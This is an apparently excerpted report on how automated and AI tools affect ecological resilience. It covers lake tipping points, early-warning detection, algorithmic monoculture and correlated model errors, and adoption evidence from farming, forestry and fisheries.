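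A narrow goal does not always damage everything else. Cox points to the US Endangered Species Act, which generally protects a particular species in the hope that its habitat will benefit too. Whether this works depends on how much of the ecosystem the species needs. He also notes that no agency could afford to measure everything that matters, so any manager, human or automated, has to simplify. Automated control could protect an ecosystem if its target were well chosen. For instance, a trout population with a healthy mix of ages would be a much better target than this year's catch.

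### Smoothing out the bad years

The lake equation leaves out weather, although much of what managers do is respond to it. In *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*, Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015) studied the effects of evening out good and bad years. They simulated a lake, a fish stock and a dry pasture, each of which could switch between a desirable state and a degraded one, and compared runs with and without efforts to reduce fluctuations over a few years.

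The simulated lake was based on Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. It stayed clear at phosphorus inflows below 1.47 grams per square metre a year and became permanently murky above 1.84. The manager ran a sewage plant and adjusted its discharge slightly to offset recent shocks. With these adjustments, swings in water quality that lasted less than about six years became smaller, but longer swings became larger, and the lake left its clear state at lower inflows than before.

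The other two systems behaved similarly. When the manager of the fish stock adjusted the catch to keep it steady, the stock collapsed at a lower harvest rate, partly because the policy also raised the average catch a little. In the pasture, managers controlled woody plants to keep the amount of grass steady, and the grass collapsed at a lower cattle density. The opposite policy, which allowed more variation from year to year and less over the long term, kept grass plentiful at every cattle density in the simulation.

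The main reason is that bad years do more harm when they come in a row. A fish stock may survive one poor year followed by a good one, but five poor years in a row can push it over a threshold. Smoothing shifts variation from isolated bad years towards runs of them. Control engineers call the exact version of this trade-off Bode's law. In a linear system, the logarithm of variance, summed over all frequencies, stays constant. If two equally wide bands of frequency each have a variance of 1, halving the variance in one band doubles it in the other, and their total rises from 2 to 2.5.

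Ecosystems are not linear, and Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that no equally complete theory exists for them. Their evidence comes from three simple models. *Should I stay or should I go?*, a modelling study of human foragers, also reports a trade-off between reducing variance and staying within safe conditions. Agreement between models makes the mechanism more plausible but cannot show how large the effect is in a real lake.

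None of Carpenter's simulated managers used AI. They followed simple rules based on a weighted average of past years and ignored the threshold. A learning system might make the problem worse by smoothing output more thoroughly. It might also do better than these rules, since Bode's law concerns controllers that respond to what has already happened. A controller that also used a good forecast of next month's rain could in principle reduce some fluctuations without causing the full increase in later fluctuations that the law predicts. The result applies most directly to automation whose only goal is steady output.

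### Using machine learning to see the threshold coming

The main reply to the argument is that machine learning could estimate the slow variable, a, which the software has not measured so far, by combining soil tests, fertiliser records and river samples. Farmers could then base their decisions on that variable. The algal bloom forecasts for Lake Erie already use nutrient levels in this way.

Even with a good estimate of a, a manager may not know where the threshold is. In the model, a manager who believes that b is 0.52 might allow a to reach 0.07 and feel safe. If b is really 0.50, 0.07 is past the threshold. Limiting a to 0.06 would be safe in both cases, but farmers would have to accept a smaller harvest to guard against a danger they can't see.

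Another method looks for signs that the threshold is close without calculating where it is. The last column of the table shows why this can work. As with the trout, a single measurement of recovery speed reveals little, but a change in that speed over time can reveal more. In the lake model, λ falls towards zero as a approaches the threshold. The effect of each disturbance then lasts longer and overlaps with the next, so fluctuations grow and successive readings become more alike. With the same weather, the variance of x is about four times as large at a = 0.07 as at a = 0.03, and the correlation between readings one season apart rises from about 0.68 to 0.91. Carpenter and colleagues describe rising variance and a shift towards slower fluctuations as warning signs in a wide range of ecosystems.

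In a 2021 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Thomas Bury and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise such patterns. They used simulated data from many randomly generated models, some approaching a threshold and some not. They reasoned that very different systems behave alike near a threshold, so a network trained on invented systems could work on real ones. They tested it on 268 data series, some real and some simulated, from ecology, climate science, epidemiology and the physics of sound and heat. It detected more of the approaching shifts than variance or correlation did, with fewer false alarms. It could also identify the kind of shift that was coming, such as a jump to a new steady state or the start of regular swings. Galaz and colleagues' 2025 report includes the detection of tipping points among the uses of AI.

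A detector that scores well in tests can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 lakes out of 1,000 are approaching a threshold, and a detector correctly classifies 90 per cent of both the endangered lakes and the safe ones. It will flag 9 endangered lakes and 99 safe ones. That many false alarms may be acceptable if an alarm only leads to more soil tests, but farmers would have reason to object if each one meant a ban on fertiliser.

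The time needed to collect data is a harder limit. With twenty seasonal readings at each level of inflow, the model's rise in correlation from 0.68 to 0.91 would have a standard error of about 0.19, so it could easily be chance. Hourly sensors would help less than one might expect, because readings an hour apart are almost identical. To measure how fast a lake recovers, researchers have to watch it recover many times, and each recovery takes longer when the lake is close to its threshold. A network trained on hundreds of similar lakes may need fewer years of data from each. This is probably the best reason to expect machine learning to improve on older methods, provided the lakes really are similar.

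Automated control can also hide the warning signal. If a treatment system pushes x back towards its target at a rate of 0.5, on top of the lake's own recovery, the variance of x grows by only about half between a = 0.03 and a = 0.07, instead of quadrupling. The treatment protects the lake while it runs, but if it breaks down or the money runs out, the lake is left near its threshold and recovers only slowly on its own. Engineers who keep a full record of the treatment could subtract its effect and recover much of the warning, so the two uses of AI can coexist if someone plans for both.

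Some shocks come without such warning because they arrive before the system has slowed down. For example, a new parasite or pest can push even a fairly healthy population past its tipping point.

People may not act even on an accurate warning. In New Brunswick, one of the provinces where foresters sprayed against budworm, computer models predicted in the 1970s that the forest would run short of wood for the mills. According to Holling, agency staff were complacent, believing they had budworm damage under control and plenty of wood to cut. The province changed its forest law only after an inventory late in the decade confirmed the shortage.

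## Models and tests: lost diversity when many users rely on one algorithm

In the lake example, one farm's extra fertiliser made almost no difference, but a hundred farms following the same software could push the lake past its threshold. Even where there is no threshold, shared advice can make a region's supply less steady. When farms make different mistakes, a good harvest on one offsets a poor harvest on another, so the region's supply is steadier than any single farm's. That protection weakens if all the farms make the same mistake in the same year.

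### Substitutes that fail at different times

In *Response diversity, ecosystem change, and resilience* (2003), Thomas Elmqvist and colleagues defined response diversity as the variety of responses to environmental change among species that contribute to the same ecosystem function.

Caribbean reefs show how diversity differs from redundancy. Fish and sea urchins both graze on algae that would otherwise smother the coral. Around Jamaica, fishing removed most of the large grazing fish, and the urchins kept the algae down until a disease killed nearly all of them in 1983 and 1984. Algae then overgrew much of the coral. More species of urchin would have added redundancy, but they would not have helped if they had all caught the disease. The fish could not catch it, so they could have replaced the urchins as grazers if enough of them had been left.

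Ecologists measure response diversity in several ways. They can group species by function and compare traits within each group, such as rooting depth or heat tolerance. They can also plot how each species' growth changes with temperature or rainfall, and check whether conditions that speed up some species' growth slow others'. A third method uses population records to compare the variance of the total population with what it would be if all the species rose and fell together. Any result applies only to a particular disturbance, since two grasses may respond differently to drought but identically to fire.

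Brian Walker and colleagues extended the idea to societies in *Response diversity as a sustainability strategy* (2023). They compare response diversity to an investor's mixed portfolio and argue that people who plan food production, public health and transport often ignore it. In their view, societies can no longer take it for granted and have to design and manage it. The paper is mainly an argument supported by examples. Variety among farmers can probably disappear faster than variety among grasses, because a farmer can copy a neighbour within a season.

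### A better algorithm that leaves both firms worse off

Computer scientists have a similar concern about what they call algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or closely similar algorithms, models or data. The usual fear is that a shock could make them all fail at once, much as one pathogen can destroy a uniform crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without a shock.

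In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, and chance decides which firm picks first. Each firm can rank the candidates by its own judgement or use an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. Suppose there are three candidates, worth 3, 2 and 1 to either firm. In one version of the model, each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's likelihood by a fixed factor, here 0.50 for a firm's own judgement and 0.46 for the algorithm. The algorithm then puts the best candidate first 60 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for a firm's own judgement. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires, using these illustrative numbers.

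| This firm uses | Other firm uses its own judgement | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own judgement | 2.241 | 2.229 |
| The algorithm | 2.277 | 2.236 |

Each firm gains by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both choose it, they average 2.236, less than the 2.241 they would get if both relied on their own judgement. The firm that hires second often still gets its first choice when the firms rank candidates separately, but always gets the second name on the list when they share a ranking. If the shared list puts the best candidate last, neither firm hires that candidate. The best candidate goes unhired in 12.7 per cent of cases when both firms use the algorithm and in 11.6 per cent when neither does.

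The loss here is only about a quarter of a per cent, and it disappears if the algorithm improves slightly, from 0.46 to 0.44. Kleinberg and Raghavan give another example in which the loss is about 4 per cent. They prove that a harmful level of accuracy always exists if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the top candidate, the first choice on either list must be better on average than the second choice on the same list. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. These conditions can fail, and in one standard model of ranking, sharing a list makes no difference. With another pattern of errors and fifteen candidates, the second firm does better by using the same list as its competitor.

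*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), a later theoretical paper, calculates the largest possible loss from this mechanism in a hiring market with shared advice and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. The mechanism applies only when users compete for something that only one of them can have. Fishing boats looking for the best grounds may compete in this way, since a boat that arrives late has to go elsewhere, but farmers choosing a sowing date do not, because any number of them can choose the same one.

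In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues defined "outcome homogenization" as the extent to which the same individuals or groups get a bad result from every decision-maker. They compared the share of people whom every system fails with the share expected if the systems failed independently. If three lenders each wrongly reject 20 per cent of applicants, all three would wrongly reject 0.8 per cent of applicants if their errors were independent, and 20 per cent if their errors were identical. In their tests, systems trained on the same data failed the same people more often, but results were mixed for systems built on a shared general-purpose model. In farming, the equivalent would be a smallholder with unusual soil that every advisory tool misreads, so consulting a second tool would not correct the error.

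### What correlation does to a regional harvest

The ecological and computational ideas meet in a short formula. Suppose *n* producers each have output that varies from year to year with variance *s*², where *s* is the standard deviation, and let *r* be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of their average output is

*s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*].

If the producers are species instead of farms, the part in brackets is a measure of synchrony that ecologists calculate from population records. It equals 1 when all the producers rise and fall together and 1/*n* when they vary independently.

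In an illustrative region of 100 farms, each farm's output has a standard deviation of 20 per cent of its normal level. If the correlation between any two farms' outputs is *r* = 0.1, the standard deviation of average output is about 6.6 per cent. At *r* = 0.6, it is about 15.5 per cent, and adding more farms barely reduces it. If harvests follow a bell curve, a regional shortfall of 20 per cent or more happens about once in 800 years at *r* = 0.1 and once in ten years at *r* = 0.6.

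If shared software raises *r* from 0.1 to 0.6 but also halves each farm's standard deviation to 10 per cent, every farmer has steadier harvests and good reason to recommend it. But the region's standard deviation rises from 6.6 to 7.8 per cent. As with the two firms, the added risk appears only in the total. To leave the region no riskier than before, the software would have to cut each farm's standard deviation to about 8.5 per cent.

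Software is unlikely to raise *r* from 0.1 to 0.6, however, because it affects only the variation that comes from decisions, not the variation from the weather that neighbouring farms share. If decisions account for a quarter of the variance, independently of the weather, and shared advice raises the correlation between farmers' decision errors from zero to 0.8, *r* rises by 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, from 0.1 to 0.3. The region's standard deviation would then be 11.1 per cent if each farm's stayed at 20. For *r* to reach 0.6, decisions would have to account for more than 60 per cent of the variance. Estimating the danger in a real region therefore requires knowing how much of the variation comes from decisions and how similar the errors in those decisions are.

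### How alike today's models are

If competing models made different mistakes, a region could keep its diversity by using several suppliers. The largest test of whether their mistakes differ is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 per cent on the second. Random guessing would have produced about 13 and 33 per cent.

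Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. Accurate models also tended to share errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures, so models may become more alike as they improve. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so two models with nothing in common would sometimes give the same one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for this.

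In another test, 20 language models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The researchers then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used language models picked at random, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so not all of the rejections were necessarily mistakes.

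Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the models work as "a single oracle with noise". The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because Spiro defines error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), so the same outcome is subtracted from every model's forecast. If two people forecast the same coin tosses by independently choosing 30 or 70 per cent at random each time, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86 by this measure, although they share no bias. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which is stronger evidence that they err in similar ways.

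Newer results vary with the task. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), six leading models judged which of two answers was better. They were right 89 per cent of the time on one dataset, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.44. By the formula for farms, *n* sources with correlation *r* are worth about *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] independent ones, so these six judges were worth about 1.9. The correlation between judges from different companies was barely lower, at 0.42. Pairing a leading model with a freely downloadable one reduced it to 0.07, which suggests a practical way to preserve some variety, although the downloadable models were less accurate.

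*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Their errors correlated at 0.83 on average, or about 0.65 when the analysis gave less weight to extreme values. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a more mixed pattern across 62 tasks, with an average correlation of 0.90 within one cluster of models but only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini. Shared errors are therefore common but not universal, so a buyer would have to test the specific models on the intended task.

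### From similar models to similar users

To compare models on questions without a correct answer, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 responses to each from every model. They converted the responses into lists of numbers that represent meaning and compared them. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, the answers seemed to fall into two main groups, time as a river and time as a weaver.

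Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated part of this work with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of 750 responses, but the rest contained a long list of other images, and time was one of the least varied of twelve topics. They also questioned the comparison, since two answers to the same request look similar partly because they share a subject and a format. Even among answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent of pairs exceeded the similarity score of 0.8 that the original study treated as a sign of convergence. The original pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some similarity remains unexplained. Neither study compared the models with people answering the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied.

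Similar models matter to a region only if people act on their output. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, 293 people wrote very short stories, and some could get ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the assisted stories as more creative on average, but those stories were about a tenth more similar to one another. By contrast, in an experiment by Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues with more than 800 people, participants who saw many AI-written examples before suggesting their own ideas produced a more varied collection. The effect on diversity seems to depend on how people encounter the AI's suggestions.

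Spiro looked for an effect outside the laboratory, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Human forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but they also moved towards the correct answer. After allowing for this, the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones made after 1 February 2023, when few people had had time to form habits of using ChatGPT. Metaculus users are also skilled forecasters who beat all three models, so they had little reason to copy the models' forecasts.

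### No measurement from farms, forests or fisheries

These experiments cover hiring, exam questions, forecasts and writing. No published study appears to have measured whether shared AI advice makes farmers, foresters or fishers act more alike. Galaz and colleagues infer a loss of variety from the economics of automation and from older research on simplified farmland. Schön and colleagues interviewed only two people for their agricultural case study and present the interviews as illustrations.

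The language-model results also may not apply to farm software, much of which uses smaller models built for one task. Two irrigation tools trained on the same satellite records might share more errors than two chatbots do, or fewer if each learns from data on its own customers' fields.

Researchers could fairly easily design a study to test whether a shared advisory tool reduces response diversity among farmers. They could offer the tool in some randomly chosen districts and not in others, then record sowing dates, crop varieties, fertiliser rates and yields for several years. Average yields would show whether the advice was good. To assess response diversity, the researchers would compare how much decisions varied within each district and how closely yields moved together after a drought or a wrong forecast. Companies that sell farm software may already hold much of this data.

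### Local data, good practice and older kinds of uniformity

A single model can give different advice to different farms. It might recommend 60 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare for one field and 110 for the next because their soils differ. Local data could make farming more varied in places where every farmer now gets the same regional recommendation. But the model can still make the same error on every farm. If it overestimates what the crop needs by 20 per cent everywhere, both fields get too much nitrogen. A wrong seasonal rainfall forecast would have a similar effect if it were used in every recommendation.

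Shared tools can also spread good practice, and accuracy may matter more than variety. In hiring simulations by Kim and colleagues, firms got the best employees when they all used the newest models, even though those models shared more errors than a random selection of models did. Harvests can also benefit from shared tools, up to a point. Suppose software raises a region's average harvest from 100 to 115 but increases the standard deviation from 6.6 to 15.5. The worst year in ten improves from about 92 to 95, while the worst year in a hundred falls from about 85 to 79. That exchange might be reasonable for a region with full grain stores but not for one without reserves.

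Hedden and Raghavan (2026) take the defence further in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 warning, but he and Hedden now argue that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose, and they caution against relying on a quick analogy with agriculture. One of their arguments is that a shared algorithm does not change the number of jobs, so if every firm rejects the same person, somebody else gets hired. That answers a worry about hiring, but it does not apply to food, because a region's total harvest is not fixed and every farm can have a bad year at once.

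They also propose combining many algorithms into one. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, the combined algorithm chose better people than separate algorithms did, and a single ordinary algorithm came last. For farms, this would mean averaging several forecasts before sending out advice. The gain depends on how independent the forecasts are. Averaging six independent sources cuts the standard deviation of the error by 59 per cent, but with the correlation of 0.44 found among the leading judges, the cut is only 27 per cent. All the farms would still share the remaining error.

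The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most persuasive is that relying on one algorithm can stop users from learning which options are best. Suppose a new drought-resistant wheat happens to do badly in its first trials. A tool that always recommends the variety with the best record will stop suggesting it, and if everyone uses that tool, nobody will discover the mistake. If one tool has a 20 per cent chance of abandoning the better wheat, the chance that five unconnected tools all do so is 0.03 per cent. Hedden and Raghavan prove a general version of this result for cases where each user can choose any option regardless of what others choose. Choosing a seed fits that condition better than hiring does. They add that large online platforms already experiment on purpose, and that a few users who ignore the advice, such as farmers who distrust the software, may be enough to keep the learning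 going.

Finally, farming was uniform in many places long before AI. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15 per cent of the US maize crop because most of the hybrid seed had the same genetic weakness. If the outputs of a region's farms already have a correlation of 0.5, a rise to 0.6 increases the standard deviation of their average output only from 14.2 to 15.5 per cent. Shared software would therefore add most to the risk where farms still differ, for example among smallholders who save their own seed and rely on local knowledge. A seed company's mistake reaches farmers at the next sowing, whereas a faulty software update can change the advice on every farm overnight. A correction to the software can reach them just as quickly if someone notices the fault in time.

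## Field evidence from farming, forestry and fishing

The danger from shared software depends on how many producers use it and what it can do without their approval. Most automated tools on farms, in forests and at sea work in a loop: sensors record the state of a field, a tree or a fish pen, a model uses the readings to make a prediction, and software recommends an action. Either a person then decides whether to accept the recommendation, or a machine carries it out directly. People sometimes reject the advice for their own reasons, so producers in a region still act somewhat differently even when they all use the same tool. There is less of this variation when machines act on their own.

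### What the farm surveys count

Farming has the best statistics. In July 2026 Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, released figures for 2023. About 18 per cent of farms with agricultural land used some form of precision farming, and these farms managed about 44 per cent of the land, according to The Brussels Times' *EU farms face stark digital divide as internet access varies by country*. On average, then, they were about 3.6 times as large as the other farms. About 7 per cent of EU farms used robots, which Eurostat defines as machines that can work without direct human intervention. The Netherlands had the highest share, about 35 per cent, according to Income Magazine's *Fermele din Cipru, Grecia și România se află pe ultimele locuri*.

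Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus among weakest EU states for farm digitalisation* (2026) shows that the 18 per cent includes soil analysis, so it is not a count of AI users. A farmer who sends soil to a laboratory may be counted. National figures are open to similar doubts. Spain's statistics office, INE (2025), found "robotic machinery" on 15.4 per cent of farms in 2023, more than twice the EU figure. Spanish farms may use more of it, or Spanish farmers may have understood the term more broadly.

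A more detailed survey by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *The state of digitalisation in EU agriculture* (Tur Cardona, Ciaian and colleagues, 2025), covered 1,444 farms in nine countries between June and October 2024. At least one digital tool made for crops was in use on 79 per cent of farms, but only 29 per cent had three or more. Most of the specialised tools were each used on between 3 and 23 per cent of farms. Adoption grew strongly from 2008 to 2020 and then slowed, and farmers had only modest plans to adopt more in the next five years. Figures for digital farming in Europe can therefore be high or low depending on what is counted. The 7 per cent figure for robots comes closest to measuring how often machines act without a person.

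The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) asks farmers one question about the use of satellite guidance, drones, electronic animal tags and robotic milking. The share answering yes fell from 27 per cent in 2023 to 22 per cent in 2025, according to USDA's *Technology Use (Farm Computer Usage and Ownership)* (2025), although Minnesota's figure rose from 32 to 36 per cent. Some of the national fall may be survey noise, because New Jersey's figure dropped from 27 to 9 per cent and it seems unlikely that so many farmers there gave up their equipment in two years.

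Larger farms are much more likely to use automatic steering. In 2023, 70 per cent of large crop farms and 52 per cent of midsize farms used it, according to USDA's *Precision agriculture use increases with farm size and varies widely by technology*. Only 9 per cent of small farms did, as the trade publisher Informa Markets reported in *USDA: Precision technology adoption higher in crops than livestock*.

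Automatic steering is the most widespread of these tools but matters least to the argument about resilience, because it keeps a tractor on a chosen line and makes no decisions about the crop. USDA's *Precision Agriculture in the Digital Era* reports that farmers used automated guidance on well over half the planted area of six major crops. Yield maps, soil maps and variable-rate equipment, which do influence what farmers put on the land, were used on only 5 to 25 per cent of the area under winter wheat, cotton, sorghum and rice, though they were more common for maize and soybeans.

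### Variable-rate fertiliser

A variable-rate fertiliser system starts with data from the harvest. Sensors on the combine measure the flow of grain while a satellite receiver records the combine's position. Software combines several years of these readings, often with soil maps or satellite images, and recommends a fertiliser rate for each part of the field. The farmer or an adviser checks the resulting map and can change it. A person may approve only one plan for the season, under which the spreader automatically makes hundreds of small adjustments as it crosses the field.

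Basso and Antle (2020), in *Digital agriculture to design sustainable agricultural systems*, argue that such maps should separate areas where yields are consistently high, consistently low or variable from year to year. They estimate that matching nitrogen to what plants need in each area could cut its use in the US Midwest by as much as 36 per cent, or 65 kilograms per hectare, which implies a present rate of about 180 kilograms per hectare.

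That saving is a calculation of what farmers could achieve. Among American adopters, Basso and Antle report only marginally lower input use on average, only slightly higher profits and minimal environmental benefits. They rely on a 2016 USDA study by David Schimmelpfennig, who estimated that variable-rate equipment raised operating profits on maize farms by about 1 per cent and mapping by nearly 3 per cent. Schimmelpfennig used a statistical comparison of farms, not an experiment, so some of the gain may reflect better managers choosing newer equipment.

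Basso and Antle blame the gap partly on incentives, because policy gives farmers little reason to use less nitrogen and companies that sell fertiliser have a reason to recommend more. They also think developers have lacked the data and computing tools to work out the right action from complicated maps. These problems can all occur even when sensors work properly and farmers are careful.

### Tracing the nitrogen claim

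In their 2021 discussion paper, Galaz and colleagues illustrated interpretation bias with the claim that many farmers use precision tools to put extra nitrogen on low-yielding land. They credit the claim to a 2020 article by Lajoie-O'Malley and colleagues, which analyses policy documents on digital agriculture, but almost the same sentence appears in Basso and Antle's April 2020 commentary. Galaz and colleagues also closely match the commentary's wording on how large farms spread their fixed costs over many acres, a point they credit to Lajoie-O'Malley in one place and to Basso and Antle in another. Basso and Antle are therefore the most likely source of the nitrogen claim too. They give no survey, reference or number to support it. Basso is a crop scientist and Antle an agricultural economist, so they may well have seen farmers do this, but the claim is expert judgement and doesn't establish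 how common the practice is.

Extra nitrogen on a poor patch is not always a mistake either. Suppose a farmer spreads 120 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare everywhere, and each kilogram adds 25 kilograms of grain until something else limits growth.

| Part of the field | Yield without fertiliser (t/ha) | Highest possible yield (t/ha) | Yield at 120 kg of nitrogen (t/ha) | Nitrogen needed (kg/ha) |
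|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep soil | 8 | 11 | 11 | 120 |
| Dry ridge | 5 | 7 | 7 | 80 |
| Patch short of nitrogen | 3 | 7 | 6 | 160 |

In this invented field, one low-yielding area needs 40 kilograms less nitrogen and the other needs 40 kilograms more, but the farmer cannot tell which is which from the yield map alone. John Sawyer and colleagues compiled nitrogen trials from several Corn Belt states and found in 2006 that yield was a poor guide to the most profitable nitrogen rate. A farmer who always cuts nitrogen where yields are low can also go wrong.

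The claim would be fairly easy to check. Many spreaders record how much they applied and where, so a researcher could compare those records with earlier yield maps from the same fields. Small test strips with extra nitrogen would then show whether the crop had needed it.

### Sprayers that act without asking

Weed control is a clearer example of software acting without a person approving each action. John Deere's See & Spray system has cameras along the arms of a sprayer. Its software distinguishes weeds from crop plants and opens the nozzles above the weeds while the machine is moving, too quickly for anyone to approve each spray. The driver sets the sensitivity beforehand and can switch back to spraying the whole field.

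The savings look substantial. Deere reported that customers used 59 per cent less herbicide on average across more than a million acres in 2024, although this is the manufacturer's own figure and is relative to spraying the whole field. In a 2024 trial on seven Iowa soybean fields covering 415 acres, researchers from Iowa State University and the Iowa Soybean Association found an average saving of 76 per cent, ranging from about 44 to 91 per cent. Much of the variation comes from how weedy a field is, so the system looks better on a clean field. Even so, these cuts are larger than any shown for variable-rate nitrogen, and they reduce the amount of herbicide applied in the same season that the farmer uses the system.

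The long-term risk is that a weed the software mistakes for a crop will survive and set seed on every farm that uses the same software. Something similar happened in rice fields, where centuries of hand weeding left behind a form of barnyard grass that looks like rice. Nobody appears to have reported weeds adapting to cameras in this way. Developers could also correct the software much faster than a village could change how it weeded, if farmers noticed the surviving weeds and reported them.

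### Harvesters that plan the cuts

In Sweden and Finland, machines do nearly all the felling. A modern harvester grips a tree, cuts it at the base and pulls the trunk through rollers that measure its length and diameter. An onboard computer predicts the shape of the unmeasured part of the trunk and recommends where to cut it. The recommendation is based on a list of the log lengths and diameters the sawmill wants and the price it will pay for each. The operator can accept the recommendation or override it, for example after seeing rot or a bend that the rollers did not detect.

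Long before deep learning, computers on harvesters calculated how to get the most money from each trunk, which is a narrow task. In a clear-cut, the owner has already chosen which trees to fell, and usually decided decades earlier which species to plant. Those decisions determine how a forest copes with storms and bark beetles. The spruce forests of central Europe that beetles devastated after the 2018 drought were uniform because of choices made by earlier generations of foresters.

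Heureka, harvest-planning software from the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences, simulates how each stand would grow under different treatments and picks the combination that best meets the user's goals. An owner can ask for the highest income or add requirements for dead wood and older trees. Depending on the request, the same optimiser can produce a plan for a single-age plantation or a mixed forest.

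Forestry machines that work without an operator are still experimental. In 2024, Pedro La Hera and colleagues described in the *Journal of Field Robotics* an unmanned vehicle that drove itself through a felled area, found logs with its cameras and picked them up. No official survey appears to count AI use in forestry the way Eurostat and USDA count precision farming. No published study appears to have tracked species mix or storm damage before and after forest owners adopted AI tools.

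### Feeders and buoys

Feed is about half the cost of farming salmon, so farmers have good reason to automate feeding. Underwater cameras show how eagerly the fish are eating and whether pellets are sinking past them. Software can detect the uneaten pellets and slow the feeder. On many Norwegian farms, a worker in a control room on land watches several pens at once and can take over. Wasting less feed lowers costs and reduces pollution under the pens.

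Better feeding sometimes uses more feed. In pond trials that Carter Ullman and colleagues published in 2019, shrimp grew largest with feeders that detected the clicking sound of shrimp eating and dispensed more feed in response. Those ponds also received more feed than ponds on a standard schedule. The farmer gains from the larger shrimp, but the effect on the surrounding water depends on how much of the extra feed ends up in the shrimp.

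Adoption figures for aquaculture need particular care because companies supply many of them. The Indonesian firm eFishery, which made automatic feeders, told investors that it had more than 400,000 in operation. Investigators hired by its board put the number at about 24,000, according to press reports in early 2025.

Tuna fleets leave drifting rafts that attract fish, each with a satellite-linked buoy. An echo sounder in the buoy estimates how much fish is underneath and sends the figure to the ship to help the captain decide which raft to visit. Machine learning can improve that estimate. Daniel Precioso and colleagues (2022) trained models on more than 5,000 catches and 6,000 raft deployments. Their best model was good at telling whether a raft had more or less than 10 tonnes of tuna beneath it, but its estimates of the actual amount were off by 21.6 tonnes on average.

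Most of the effect on catches comes from buoys that fleets were already using before this modelling. Gwenaëlle Wain and colleagues (2021) compared catches by French vessels and estimated that an echo sounder on a ship's own raft raised the catch from each setting of the nets by roughly a tenth. This saves crews fuel and time, but it also means that each day at sea kills more fish, and it can hide a decline in the stock, as in the Lake Michigan case. If the catch rate varies with the size of the stock to the power of 0.7, which is close to what Shelton Harley and colleagues found for many fisheries in 2001, halving the stock lowers the catch rate by only 38 per cent. Buoys that lead boats straight to the remaining fish could make the catch rate an even weaker sign of decline.

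Fishing vessels have also become better at catching fish for reasons unrelated to AI. Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly (2019) collected estimates of the yearly increase in a vessel's catching power from better engines, nets and electronics, and most fell between 2 and 4 per cent. At 3 per cent, a fleet's catching power doubles in about 24 years even if the number of boats stays the same. Regulators can respond without knowing which device is responsible. The Indian Ocean Tuna Commission cut the number of buoys each vessel may follow from 550 in its 2015 rules to 300 in its 2019 rules.

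AI has also helped people monitor fishing. Fernando Paolo and colleagues (2024), working with the non-profit Global Fishing Watch, applied deep learning to satellite images from 2017 to 2021, more than anyone could have gone through by hand. They found that about three-quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking systems. A fisheries agency has a better chance of limiting the catch if it knows where the boats are.

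### Small producers and the mobile phone

Much of the equipment described so far is inaccessible to small producers. Galaz and colleagues note that even simple farm technologies without AI are often too expensive for poor people in rural communities. Zia Mehrabi and colleagues (2020) estimated that 3G or 4G mobile service reached only 24 to 37 per cent of the world's farms smaller than one hectare, compared with 74 to 80 per cent of farms larger than 200 hectares. Coverage has since improved, but that does not make the equipment affordable.

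Farmers' adoption of digital technologies varies with their training and whether they farm part-time, as well as with farm size. After allowing for other differences, Tur Cardona and colleagues found that larger farms in Europe adopted 10 to 84 per cent more digital technologies, depending on the category. Specialised training was associated with an increase of 14 to 71 per cent, and part-time farmers adopted 10 to 33 per cent fewer. A small farmer with good training may therefore be better placed to adopt them than farm size alone suggests. The OECD's *AI in agriculture* recommends grants for companies that develop robots for small European farms, and common standards to stop large equipment makers from monopolising the market.

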